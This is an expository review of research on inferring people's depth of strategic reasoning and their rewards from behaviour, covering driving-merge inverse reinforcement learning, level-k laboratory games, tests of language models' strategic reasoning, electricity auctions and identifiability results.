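Tian and colleagues also ran two baselines on the simulated data, but they describe this comparison as mainly a "sanity check". Their algorithm should perform best because the simulated agents reason exactly as it assumes. The test shows that the derivatives and the search work well enough to recover rewards when the model's assumptions hold. A harder test would simulate agents who break those assumptions, for example by responding to a mixture of lower levels, and measure how far the learned rewards are from the true ones.

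### Real drivers at a forced merge

The real driving data come from the INTERACTION dataset, which includes traffic recordings from roundabouts in the United States and a forced merge in China. Tian and colleagues used the merge, where the lower lane ends. They trained on 30 two-car interactions and tested on another 15, with positions recorded every half-second.

The researchers compared their algorithm with two others that use the same reward features but assume in advance how drivers reason. To their knowledge, this was the first quantitative comparison, on real driving data, between inferring people's levels of reasoning and assigning them leader and follower roles.

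The PR2 baseline takes its name from probabilistic recursive reasoning, a framework by Wen and colleagues. It assumes that every driver reasons exactly one step about the other. Tian and colleagues put the resulting policies into their learning procedure and left out the step that infers reasoning levels. PR2 is the more informative comparison because most of the rest of the method stays the same.

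The leader-follower baseline is maximum-entropy IRL with assigned roles and known trajectories, as in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

To test the methods, Tian and colleagues regenerated the 15 test encounters using each method's learned rewards and model of interaction. They measured the average distance between the regenerated and recorded trajectories, and how often the regenerated drivers correctly decided whether to yield.

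| Method | Average trajectory error | Share of yield decisions correct | Equivalent count out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 10.86 | 0.93 | 14 |
| PR2 (everyone reasons one step) | 17.38 | 0.73 | 11 |
| Leader-follower | 24.02 | 0.60 | 9 |

The counts in the last column were calculated from the shares and do not appear in the paper. If Tian and colleagues scored each driver separately, the shares would correspond to 28, 22 and 18 decisions out of 30.

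Inferring levels reduced the trajectory error by 38% compared with PR2 and by 55% compared with the leader-follower method. The paper does not give a unit for the error. If the unit is metres, even the best method was off by more than two car lengths on average. It would then have predicted who would go first much better than where the cars would be.

### Why the baselines went wrong

Tian and colleagues chose one test encounter for its complexity. Both drivers speed up at first. The lower-lane driver then slows slightly, sees the upper-lane driver slow down too, and speeds up again to merge. The algorithm with inferred levels reproduced this sequence, while the baselines failed.

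PR2 produced a deadlock in which both drivers held back until the end of the lane forced the lower-lane driver to merge. The Go/Yield game shows how this can happen when both drivers reason one step. If level 0 treats the other car as stationary, a level-1 driver yields 87% of the time, so two level-1 drivers both yield about three quarters of the time. A level-1 driver who meets a level-2 driver usually avoids the deadlock, because the level-2 driver goes 96% of the time. An algorithm that can assign the two drivers different levels can therefore explain why one goes and the other waits without giving them very different rewards.

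When the leader-follower method regenerated the encounter, the lower-lane driver yielded, but the real driver had merged first. Tian and colleagues explain that each simulated driver tried to accommodate the other's recorded trajectory instead of reacting to what the other did in the simulation, so their plans were incompatible.

This failure is somewhat surprising, because the method had the upper-lane driver's real trajectory, including the slowdown that made room. The learned weights may partly explain it. The leader-follower method gave the lower-lane driver a strong preference for safety and comfort, and such a driver might wait even when there is a gap.

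### How strong the comparison is

Fifteen encounters are too few to rank the methods with confidence by their yield decisions. The inferred-levels method and PR2 differ by three encounters. Even if they disagreed only on those three, which is the most favourable case for the inferred-levels method, two equally good methods would produce a result that one-sided a quarter of the time. The five-encounter difference from the leader-follower method is stronger evidence, since the same calculation gives one in sixteen. The trajectory errors might give a clearer answer because they are not just a yes or no, but Tian and colleagues report only their averages, so readers cannot tell whether a few bad reconstructions account for the difference.

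Tian and colleagues also do not report how often each driver merged first, so readers cannot compare PR2 with a rule that always predicts the same driver. If the lower-lane driver merged first in, say, 11 of the 15 encounters, a rule that always predicted this would do as well as PR2.

Tian and colleagues also do not explain how they chose the levels of the drivers in the test set. To regenerate an encounter, the model needs a level for each driver as well as the rewards learned from the training data. If they inferred the levels from the complete test recordings, the model had already used the outcome it was supposed to reproduce. The leader-follower method also used the test recordings, since it took each driver's recorded trajectory as given. The results are therefore better evidence of how well each method can reconstruct an encounter than of how well it would forecast one from the first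 second or two.

On the training data, the method with inferred levels gave the recorded behaviour a higher likelihood than either baseline did. Tian and colleagues note that it was ahead from the earliest rounds of learning, and attribute this to its greater flexibility. This seems right, because the method could fit differences between encounters by changing the drivers' levels, while PR2 had to fit them all with the same level. The early lead therefore didn't come from better rewards, which the algorithm had hardly begun to learn.

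The scoring may also explain part of the lead on the training data. In the simulated tests, Tian and colleagues plotted the averaged score J, which their algorithm maximises, rather than the exact log-likelihood. If they did the same here, J could exceed the exact score by up to 0.69 per driver with two possible levels, or about 42 over 30 encounters. The baselines have no hidden levels, so their scores would not be inflated in this way. The results on the test encounters are not affected.

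Two further comparisons would help to show what the hidden levels contribute. One is with an equilibrium method, which Tian and colleagues did not include in the tests, although they argue against assuming equilibrium. The other is with a model that fixes a different level for each role, such as level 1 for every merging driver and level 2 for every driver already in the lane. If that model predicted just as well, the improvement over PR2 would come from letting the two roles differ, and the observer wouldn't need to infer a level for each person.

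### Three accounts of what the drivers want

Tian and colleagues ran each method 15 times from random starting weights. The methods reached quite different conclusions about the same recordings.

| Method | Merging driver cares most about | Driver already in the lane cares most about |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | A balance of progress, comfort and safety | Progress and comfort |
| PR2 | Safety and comfort | Safety and comfort |
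| Leader-follower | Safety and comfort | Safety in some runs, progress in others |

PR2's results follow from its assumption that all drivers reason equally deeply. Under that assumption, the method has to explain any hesitation through the rewards, most obviously as a strong concern for safety. In the leader-follower method, the weights for the driver already in the lane settled into two separate clusters, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the assigned roles. A single run of that method could produce either description of the same drivers, depending on the starting weights.

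Tian and colleagues consider their own method's results the most plausible because those results match the common experience that drivers with right of way rely on others to keep the encounter safe. This is reasonable but weak support, since a driver in the main lane who cares a great deal about safety but confidently expects the merging car to wait would also keep going. The algorithm infers a low weight on safety from this behaviour partly because of the levels it has assigned and the level-0 driver it started from.

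Good prediction on the test encounters is evidence that the rewards, levels, features and level-0 policy together capture something regular about how people drive at this merge, and that the algorithm has not just memorised the 30 training encounters. This result does not confirm each component separately, because an error in the rewards can compensate for an error in the expectations attributed to the drivers.

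The earlier driver who merges half the time shows why this matters. Equal weights on danger and progress fit that behaviour, but so does weighting danger nine times as heavily as progress, if the driver expects others to yield nine times in ten. Both explanations predict every future encounter at that junction equally well. Suppose drivers then learn from a road sign that 70% of others yield there. With a reward of 1 for progress and a rationality coefficient of 1, a driver with equal weights would merge 60% of the time, and one with the ninefold weight on danger would merge 12% of the time.

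The 15 test encounters come from the same location as the training data, so they do not include a change of this kind. A more direct test of the rewards would change what drivers expect without changing what they want, and check whether the learned weights still predict their behaviour. Researchers could do this in a driving simulator by telling people how the other car is programmed. Predicting behaviour at a different merge would also be useful, though a failure could mean that people reason to a different depth there, as they did across different laboratory games.

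Other studies had already used larger sets of recordings. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used 134 merging trajectories from Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, 80 for training and 54 for testing. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) selected 233 pairs of interacting cars at a roundabout from the same INTERACTION dataset. Neither study inferred reasoning levels, but a test on 233 pairs would give a much clearer comparison than one on 45. A limited search of work up to October 2026 found no independent replication of the driving result and no larger driving study of the same method, though either may exist.

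## When behaviour reveals the level if the rewards are known

In the merge recordings, both what the drivers wanted and how deeply they reasoned were unknown. In a laboratory game the experimenter sets the payoffs, so only the players' level of reasoning is unknown, but their behaviour may still not reveal it.

### A different action for every level

Zhang and Sarkar state the basic requirement in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. The level-1 action is the best response to the level-0 action, the level-2 action is the best response to the level-1 action, and so on. The game distinguishes levels up to K if the actions of levels 0 to K are all different. An observer who sees one of these actions can then infer the player's level, provided that the player makes no errors and the observer is right about level 0.

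The division game mentioned earlier fails this test because a level-2 player makes the same claim as a level-0 player. Neither player gets anything if the two claims exceed the pool, so a player who values every item does best to claim exactly what the other leaves. Players at even levels therefore all make the level-0 claim, and players at odd levels all claim the rest. This is true for any level-0 claim and however much the players value each item, so adjusting those values doesn't distinguish level 2 from level 0.

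No game with finitely many actions can distinguish every level. Each level's action depends only on the action of the level below, so once an action recurs, the sequence either cycles or stays on that action. If the sequence contains m different actions, the game can distinguish at most levels 0 to m − 1.

The number m can be much smaller than the number of available actions. In one of Zhang and Sarkar's games, players ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and get a large bonus for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player. The sequence starts at 70 and goes down in twos, so it includes only 11 of the 21 amounts. In the Go/Yield game without noise, level 3 already repeats level 1.

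Zhang and Sarkar also built a new game, Ring 11–20. Five players sit in a ring, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and earns that amount. A player earns 10 more if their number is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, and 3 more if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. A level-k player expects both neighbours to be at level k−1.

Level 0 ignores the bonuses and picks 20. Against two neighbours who pick 20, a player earns 27 by picking 17, so that is level 1's choice. Level 2 picks 14 and level 3 picks 11 for the same reason. Level 4 expects both neighbours to pick 11. Going down to 8 would earn 18, and picking 20 would earn 20 without a bonus, but 18 is 7 above the right neighbour and earns 21. Level 4 therefore jumps up to 18. The full sequence is

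20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

and level 10 picks 20 again. The game distinguishes levels 0 to 9, but a player who picks 20 could be at level 0 or level 10.

The upward jumps help show how a player reached an answer. In the game with amounts from 50 to 70, someone who works out the first step can find any later one by repeatedly subtracting 2. But in Ring 11–20, someone who keeps subtracting 3 gets 8 at level 4, which is not the choice of any level.

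### The 11–20 game with people

Ring 11–20 is based on the two-player 11–20 game, which Arad and Rubinstein (2012) introduced in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Each player receives the number of shekels they ask for, plus 20 more if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. Level 0 asks for 20, level 1 for 19, level 2 for 18, and so on.

Arad and Rubinstein chose this game because its predictions do not depend on fine details of the model. A level-1 player asks for 19 whether they expect a level-0 player to ask for 20 or to choose at random. A level-2 player doesn't need to be certain that the other player is level 1 to ask for 18, because 18 is the best request whenever more than 52.5% of the others ask for 19.

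Of 108 economics students, 6% asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18 and 32% for 17. The remaining 20% asked for 16 or less, which would put them at levels 4 to 9. But when Arad and Rubinstein asked the students afterwards to explain their choices, nobody who had asked for 11 to 15 described five or more steps of reasoning, and only one student described 16 as a fourth step. Many of those who asked for 16 or less said they had guessed. So even when each level prescribes a different action, a person can choose an action without reasoning at the level that prescribes it.

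The action for each level also depends on what players believe about the lower levels. Arad and Rubinstein fitted a cognitive hierarchy to the same choices and estimated an average of 2.36 steps. In that model, players at level 3 and above all ask for 17. An observer who assumes a cognitive hierarchy therefore can't tell level 3 from level 6 in this game, while one who assumes strict level-k beliefs can.

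A second version also gave the bonus to a player who asked for 20 when the other asked for 11. This doesn't change what levels 0 to 3 should do, but of 72 students, 47% asked for 19, compared with 12% in the first version, and 10% asked for 17, compared with 32%. Making 20 more attractive seems to have led students to expect more level-0 play and so to stop after one step. The game can reveal the level at which someone acted on that occasion, but earlier experiments showed that the same person may act at another level elsewhere.

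### A wrong level 0 shifts everything above it

In Ring 11–20, a wrong assumption about level 0 also makes the observer misjudge higher levels. Suppose players reason from a level-0 choice of 11, but the observer assumes it is 20. Players at levels 1, 2 and 3 then pick 18, 15 and 12, which the observer takes for levels 4, 5 and 6. A level-7 player picks 20, so the observer takes them for level 0, as if they had not thought about the others.

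More data can make the observer more confident in the wrong level. In the Go/Yield game with p = 2, c = 1 and λ = 2, suppose level 0 treats the other car as stationary, so level-1 drivers go only 13% of the time. An observer who assumes that level 0 chooses uniformly expects level 1 to go 73% of the time and level 2 to go 40% of the time. Frequent yielding therefore looks more like level 2, and after ten encounters with a level-1 driver, this observer would typically favour level 2 by nearly 500 to 1. The observer can detect the mistake only by also checking how well each level's prediction fits the data, since 13% is far from both.

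Something similar may have happened in research on hide-and-seek games. Arad and Rubinstein describe a study by Crawford and Iriberri whose assumptions about level 0 implied that many players reasoned at levels 3 and 4. Penczynski later analysed the arguments that players gave in the same game. He found that players started from different points and that few reasoned more than two steps beyond their own.

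In the guessing game, an experimenter can measure the starting point directly. Hahn and colleagues point out that if the target is the whole average, everyone who reasons in steps should guess the number they expect from level-0 players, however many steps they take. If someone guesses 60 in this version and 15 when the target is half the average, the second guess is two steps from the starting point of 60.

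Even if we know the starting point, we don't know what the player believes about the lower levels. If the same person had guessed 22.5, they could be a level-2 player who expects equal numbers of level-0 and level-1 players, or a level-3 player who expects a different mix of lower-level players.

### Ring games that need no level 0

Experimenters can also measure people's depth of reasoning without specifying a level-0 policy. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) did this with an earlier kind of ring game. Four players are arranged in a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's. One of player 4's actions is best whatever anyone else does. The experimenter compares two games that differ only in player 4's payoffs, which make a different action best for player 4 in each game.

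Each person plays both games in every position. In position 4, a rational person changes their action between the games. In position 3, a person has a reason to change only if they believe player 4 is rational. In position 2, they must also believe that player 3 believes player 4 is rational, and position 1 adds one more step. The positions where a person's choice changes therefore show how many steps of reasoning they take, which economists call the order of rationality.

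This design, like others, requires an assumption, which is that people who reason only a certain number of steps ignore changes in payoffs further round the ring. Kneeland describes it as considerably weaker than the assumptions of other designs. People can expect anything from a player who doesn't reason, as long as they expect the same in both games.

Kneeland found that 93% of people were rational, 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% held second-order beliefs in others' rationality, and 22% held such beliefs to at least the third order. By subtraction, 7% were not rational by this measure, 22% took one step of reasoning, 27% took two, 22% took three, and 22% took four or more.

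These people reasoned much further than Wright and Leyton-Brown's fitted quantal cognitive hierarchy would predict, since it puts only about 30% of people at level 2 or above. The games may explain part of the gap, because an action that is plainly best for player 4 gives everyone a clear place to begin. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, warn that the choice of game can affect, and even invalidate, the order of rationality an experimenter finds. They propose a new class of ring games to deal with this.

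Unlike player 4, no driver in a merge has an obviously best action. Reward learning also requires the probability of every action, which an order of rationality does not provide. The comparison could still carry over to traffic. If something changes only what the other driver wants, a level-1 driver who expects the other to behave randomly should ignore the change, while a level-2 driver should respond to it.

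### How many observations noise requires

When people choose noisily, one action is rarely enough to identify a level. Each action multiplies the odds between two levels by the ratio of the probabilities that the levels assign to it. If a driver's true level goes with probability g₁ and the other candidate level goes with probability g₂, the logarithm of the odds moves towards the true level by an average of

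D = g₁ · log(g₁/g₂) + (1 − g₁) · log((1 − g₁)/(1 − g₂))

per encounter. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. An observer who starts with even odds and wants to be 95% sure needs odds of 19 to 1. The logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so this typically takes about 2.94/D encounters. When the two probabilities are close, D is roughly (g₁ − g₂)² / (2g₁(1 − g₁)), so halving the gap between them quadruples the number of encounters needed.

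The table applies this to the Go/Yield game with p = 2, c = 1 and a uniform level 0.

| Levels to tell apart | Rationality coefficient λ | Probabilities of going | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.73 and 0.40 | about 13 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.73 and 0.83 | 100 to 110 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.62 and 0.53 | about 180 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.62 and 0.60 | about 2,500 |

All these figures assume that the observer knows λ and that the driver stays at one level across independent encounters. Successive half-second observations of one merge provide much less information, because a car that has started to merge usually continues.

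Less noise doesn't always make the task easier. Recognising that a level-3 driver is not level 1 takes about 112 encounters at λ = 2 and 24 at λ = 4, but 438 at λ = 10. At λ = 4, level 1 still yields 12% of the time while level 3 hardly ever does, so a long run without yielding is evidence for level 3. At λ = 10, both levels almost always go, so the observer learns little from seeing a driver go.

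An experimenter can reduce the number of encounters needed to identify a person's level by choosing payoffs that make the levels behave differently. With λ = 2 and the collision penalty of 3 considered earlier, level 1 mostly yields and level 2 mostly goes, so about five encounters are enough. Someone who only watches traffic has to wait for situations where the levels differ this much.

### Levels fitted to language models

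Language models are convenient subjects for these methods because researchers can set the payoffs and collect as many choices as they like. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six language models play 15 small games, with 30 rounds per game. They fitted a level-k model with a separate error rate for each level, and a Poisson cognitive hierarchy. In both, level 0 chooses uniformly at random.

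The average levels were low and depended on the model used for the fit. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average in the level-k model, at 1.13. In the Poisson model its average was 0.75, well below GPT-4o's 1.25 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 1.22.

Liu and colleagues included only levels 0 to 3, partly because levels 3 and 4 gave nearly identical predictions. That is a good reason to leave out level 4 when the aim is to predict choices, but it doesn't show that the language models stop at level 3, because we can't tell which level a player has reached from games in which both levels act alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the 15 games, every level above 0 takes the same action.

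Errors also make it hard to identify the level. Suppose a language model chooses level 1's action 80% of the time in a game with two actions. It could always be at level 1 and make errors 20% of the time, for an average level of 1. Or it could be at level 0 in 40% of rounds and play level 1 perfectly in the rest, for an average of 0.6. Both descriptions fit the choices in that game equally well, however many rounds the researchers record.

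Zhang and Sarkar avoided the overlap between levels by using only games that distinguish them. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on Ring 11–20 and three two-player games. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level, and the correct answer was the action one level higher. Another language model read each player's written reasoning, without seeing the chosen action, and extracted what the player expected its opponent to do. They could then compare each player's stated depth with the depth at which it acted.

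The stated and acted depths were almost the same throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to play one level too low when the correct level was above 4. Its written steps were mostly correct best responses, but it took too few of them. The wording of the prompts also changes above level 4, from describing how the opponent thinks to giving the opponent's level as a number, so greater depth may not be the cause of the errors.

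In the other condition, the prompt gave no description, but the players could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions. Zhang and Sarkar generated these with a quantal response, rescaling the payoffs so that λ means much the same in each game. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four language models when the past actions were generated with λ = 10.

| Game | Opponent's level described | Opponent's level inferred from 30 actions |
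|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 (50 to 70) | 49.0–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |
| All-pay auction | 54.0–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Nash demand game | 49.0–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |

With more noise, accuracy fell, and stated depth no longer matched the depth acted on. At λ = 1, this is partly because the data contain little information. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-1 opponent at this noise level makes its most likely request only about 10% of the time, and 30 of its actions typically favour level 1 over level 2 by only about two to one.

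The very low scores at λ = 10 need another explanation, because past actions usually reveal the level at that setting. Zhang and Sarkar count an action as correct if it is the best response to an opponent who makes no errors, but the opponents in the histories make errors, and a good player should allow for them.

In the all-pay auction, both players bid from 0 to 10 and pay their bids, and the higher bid wins 12. A level-1 opponent bids 1 about two thirds of the time and usually bids more otherwise. The answer scored as correct against this opponent is a bid of 2, which earns 7.4 on average, but a bid of 3 earns 8.1. By the same calculation for the other levels, a player who maximised expected reward would be exactly right at one target level in ten and within one level at nine in ten. The language models were exactly right in 10–18% of trials and within one level in 77.5–89.5%.

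The Nash demand game has the same problem. Each player demands a number from 1 to 20 and receives it if the two demands total at most 20. Otherwise the player with the lower demand receives 80% of it and the other player receives nothing. Against a level-1 opponent, the correct answer of 18 earns about 6 on average, while 15 earns about 10.5.

Even in the modified 11–20 game, the language models asked for 70 in 64 of the 80 trials where the correct answer was 50. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to level 0. But expected reward could also explain it, because asking for 50 earns an average of 68.3 against the noisy level-9 opponent in those trials, while asking for 70 guarantees 70. Expected reward explains Ring 11–20 less well, since the language models scored higher there than a player maximising expected reward would.

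An observer who infers levels from the error-free sequence can therefore misjudge a player who expects others to make mistakes. The quantal models described earlier avoid this because each level's policy accounts for the mistakes that players at that level expect, but the observer then has to know how large and frequent players expect those mistakes to be.

Improving with experience is not clear evidence of reasoning about others either. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 50 GPT-5 agents decide whether to join a shared project at a price that changed each round. In equilibrium, the number who join depends on the current price, not on past ones. When prices rose steadily and the agents' payoffs depended only weakly on each other, seeing three rounds of history reduced the typical error from about 6 participants to 0.8. When prices jumped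 between high and low, the error was 6.5 with six rounds of history and 6.7 with none. History did help in another sequence without a steady trend, labelled "diverging", where the error fell to 3.3.

### Electricity bidders with known costs

Outside the laboratory, an observer seldom knows the payoffs. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) studied an exception, the Texas electricity market, where they had detailed data on generating firms' bids and production costs.

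Hortaçsu and colleagues study an electricity auction that balances supply and demand each hour. Firms offer to produce more or less than they scheduled the day before, at prices they choose, and everyone receives the market-clearing price. A high bid could mean that a firm's plants are expensive to run, or that the firm misjudges how its rivals will bid. Prices alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a firm's measured costs show whether the first is true. The researchers could therefore use the gap between bids and costs to estimate each firm's level in a cognitive hierarchy.

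Levels varied widely, and firm size predicted them best. In a presentation of the study, the researchers compare a company that had 13 generating units and about 18,000 megawatts of capacity with a municipal utility that had two units and about 500 megawatts. Managers' academic training also mattered, but less. Firms at low levels often bid so high that their cheap plants sat idle while costlier ones ran. In simulations, raising these firms to the median level increased efficiency by 9–16%.

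Large firms may reason more deeply because they have more skilled staff, or because they gain more from a good bid and so put more effort into it. The second explanation would fit the model of Alaoui and Penta, in which depth depends on the stakes. In that case, a small firm's estimated level might change if the firm had more to gain.

A two-month outage at a nuclear plant provided a separate check. The outage made each firm's bids matter more for the price, and firms with high estimated levels adjusted to this while those with low levels did not. Hortaçsu and colleagues also estimated the model without the outage data and used it to predict profits during those months. Its predictions were better than those of a model in which every firm makes the best response to its rivals' actual bids.

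This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original bids, because the levels still predicted behaviour after conditions changed. It does not confirm every part of the model. Pakes (2017), discussing an earlier draft, noted that the researchers had little prior work to rely on and had to make detailed, empirically untested assumptions.

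## Telling a different level from a different reward

In traffic, both the payoffs and the drivers' levels are unknown. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. In the Go/Yield game, the level and the reward weights are not jointly identifiable from recordings of a single kind of encounter.

### Different drivers who behave alike

A driver who expects the other to go with probability g expects a reward of p − (p + c) · g from going and 0 from yielding. Suppose we swap the gain from progress, p, with the cost of a collision, c, and also replace g with 1 − g. The expected reward of going becomes

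c − (p + c) · (1 − g) = −[ p − (p + c) · g ]

The sign flips, so under quantal response the probability of going becomes what the probability of yielding was.

A uniform level-0 driver goes half the time under both sets of payoffs, so a level-1 driver expects the same behaviour in both cases. Swapping p and c changes the level-1 driver's probability of going from x to 1 − x. This changes what a level-2 driver expects in the same way, so the level-2 driver's probability also changes to its complement, as does the probability at every higher level. With λ = 2, drivers at levels 1, 2 and 3 go with probabilities 0.73, 0.40 and 0.83 when p = 2 and c = 1, and 0.27, 0.60 and 0.17 when p = 1 and c = 2.

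If drivers choose without noise, those who care more about progress than safety (p > c) go at odd levels and yield at even levels from 2 upwards. Those who care more about safety do the reverse. A driver who always yields could therefore be a progress-minded driver at an even level or a safety-minded driver at an odd level, and watching the same driver yield more times doesn't show which.

When drivers choose noisily, the observer can also measure how often they go, but one frequency can't determine p, c and the level. At λ = 2, the logarithm of a level-1 driver's odds of going is p − c. The log odds for the level-2 driver with p = 2 and c = 1 are −0.386. Any level-1 driver with p − c = −0.386 therefore goes equally often, with probability 0.40, whether p = 1 and c = 1.386 or p = 3 and c = 3.386.

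Even knowing the level may not be enough to identify the reward. For a level-2 driver with p = 2, collision costs of 1 and about 1.41 both give a probability of 0.40. Raising the cost from the first value to the second makes a collision worse, but it also makes the expected level-1 opponent more likely to yield, and the two effects cancel out.

### Situations that break the tie

Suppose the same drivers meet a test car that they know goes half the time. Each driver now expects g = 0.50 whatever their level, so their probability of going depends only on p, c and λ. The level-2 driver with p = 2 and c = 1 goes with probability 0.73, and the level-1 driver with p = 1 and c = 1.386 still goes with probability 0.40. By the earlier calculation, about 13 of these encounters would usually be enough to tell the two drivers apart with 95% confidence.

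The table adds two more situations and a third candidate, which the test car doesn't rule out. In the last column, progress is worth 1 more to both drivers, and both know it.

| Driver | Ordinary encounter | Other goes half the time | Other is certain to go | Progress worth 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, p = 2, c = 1 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Level 1, p = 1, c = 1.386 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
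| Level 4, p = 1.77, c = 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

When the payoffs change so that progress is worth more, the level-1 driver goes more often, but the level-2 driver goes less often because they expect the other driver to be keener to go. The observer can therefore tell levels 1 and 2 apart if they know that progress became more valuable, even if they don't know by how much.

Separating level 2 from level 4 requires another situation with a known opponent. If a driver knows that the other will go with probability g, the log-odds of going are λp − λ(p + c) · g. Two situations with different known values of g give two linear equations, which determine both weights, p and c, once λ is fixed. The level is then the only unknown left to infer from the ordinary encounters, as in a laboratory game with known payoffs.

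This method requires people's rewards, but not their levels, to stay the same across situations, because level doesn't affect their choices when the opponent's behaviour is known. This is an advantage because Georganas and colleagues found that people's levels varied between games. But their participants rarely chose an action that was best whatever the opponent did, so people may not respond to a known opponent as the model predicts.

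Ordinary traffic includes opponents whose behaviour is nearly certain, such as a tram that can't stop in time. But hitting a tram is worse than hitting a car, so the observer would have to include that difference in the reward features before using the same weights for both.

### What an observer can learn from mistakes

An observer who can choose the known opponents can learn rewards much faster if people make mistakes. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which a leader announces the probability of each of their actions and a follower then responds. The follower knows these probabilities, just as the drivers know the test car's, and so doesn't need to work out how deeply the leader reasons.

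A perfect follower always takes the best action, so a leader watching it can't learn how much worse the other actions are. In an example by Wu and colleagues, one of the follower's actions always earns 1 and the other always earns 0.9. The leader can learn only that the second action is worse, because a perfect follower never takes it. A noisy follower also reveals the size of the difference, because it chooses actions of nearly equal value nearly equally often.

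The size of the difference can matter a great deal to the leader. In the example, one of the leader's choices earns 1.1 if the follower takes the better action but loses 99 if the follower takes the inferior one. The other choice earns 0.9 if the follower takes the better action and 100 if the follower takes the inferior one. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people had a rationality coefficient of 7.6, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At that value the follower would take the inferior action 32% of the time. The first choice, which is best against a perfect follower, would then lose about 31 on average, while the second would earn about 32.

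Wu and colleagues prove that a leader with m actions can recover the follower's payoffs from the responses to m well-chosen announcements, no matter how many actions the follower has. In the Go/Yield game m is 2, which matches the two equations above. For each leader action, the responses determine only the differences between the follower's payoffs, since adding the same amount to all of them doesn't affect the follower's choice.

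That result assumes the leader sees the follower's exact probabilities. If the leader sees only individual choices, the number it must see grows linearly with m, roughly linearly with the number of follower actions, and with the inverse square of the permitted error. With perfect followers, earlier methods could need a number of choices that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

Noise helps only if mistakes are common enough for the observer to count. At a coefficient of 7.6, a follower would choose an action that is worse by 1, the largest possible difference, about once in 2,000 choices. The observer also has to know the coefficient to turn frequencies into payoffs, and usually nobody has measured it.

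### Large rewards or careful choices

Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so p and c affect behaviour in the Go/Yield game only through the products λp and λc. A driver who cares a lot about everything but chooses carelessly therefore looks the same in every column of the table as one who cares less but chooses carefully.

This second ambiguity is milder than the one between level and reward. It doesn't affect the ratio of c to p, or the level if all drivers share the same λ. But it matters when an observer compares people, because one driver may appear to want everything twice as much as another when the first driver only chooses more consistently.

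Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, set out when an observer can estimate reward weights and the temperature, τ = 1/λ, together. They study zero-sum games in which both players follow a quantal response equilibrium and each payoff is a weighted sum of known features. In such an equilibrium, every action a satisfies

τ · log( μ(a) / μ(1) ) = expected payoff of action a − expected payoff of action 1

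where μ(a) is how often the player takes action a, and the expected payoffs use the opponent's equilibrium frequencies. The observer counts how often each player takes each action, puts these frequencies into the equations, and solves for the weights by least squares. This gives the weights divided by τ.

To separate the two, Virk and colleagues assume that the observer knows the overall size of the weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. They prove that the weights and the temperature are then identifiable if and only if two conditions hold:

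- The equations contain enough independent information to determine all the weights. A game with m actions for one player and n for the other supplies m + n − 2 equations, so it can identify at most that many weights.
- The players do not choose all their actions equally often. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium is uniform at any stakes and any temperature, so behaviour reveals neither.

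If every action also has a probability safely above zero, the errors in both estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the error. In simulated games with ten actions per player, the errors shrank at very nearly this rate. Virk and colleagues extend the method to Markov games, where the observer also needs data from every state. Their proof assumes the transition probabilities are known, but estimating them from the data added very little error in a simulation with eight states.

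They also compared their method with a standard one that needs the temperature as an input. The true temperature was 2, and each method used 10,000 observations.

| Method | Temperature used | Error in the reward weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blind method | estimated | 0.12 |
| Standard method | 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Standard method | 1 | 0.50 |
| Standard method | 4 | 1.04 |

A mistake in scale alone would produce almost exactly these large errors. The true weights have size 1, so halving them gives an error of 0.5 and doubling them gives an error of 1. The blind method avoids these errors because it has the correct size of the weights instead of the correct temperature. If the assumed size were wrong, the method would still recover the relative importance of the features, but its temperature estimate would be wrong by the same factor.

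The equilibrium assumption is a bigger problem if players misjudge each other's depth. Suppose an observer of the Go/Yield game takes each driver's expectation from the other's actual behaviour, as this method does, and already knows that p = 2 and λ = 2. A level-1 driver expects the other driver to go 50% of the time, but meets a level-2 driver who goes 40% of the time. The observer would infer a collision cost of 1.71 for the level-1 driver, when the true cost is 1. The observer would get the level-2 driver's cost right, because that driver correctly expects the other to go 73% of the time.

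### Can behaviour alone reveal preferences?

So far the observer has chosen among a few levels and assumed that people prefer better actions to worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can still identify without such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. A reasoning level, a level-0 policy and a rationality coefficient together define one kind of planner.

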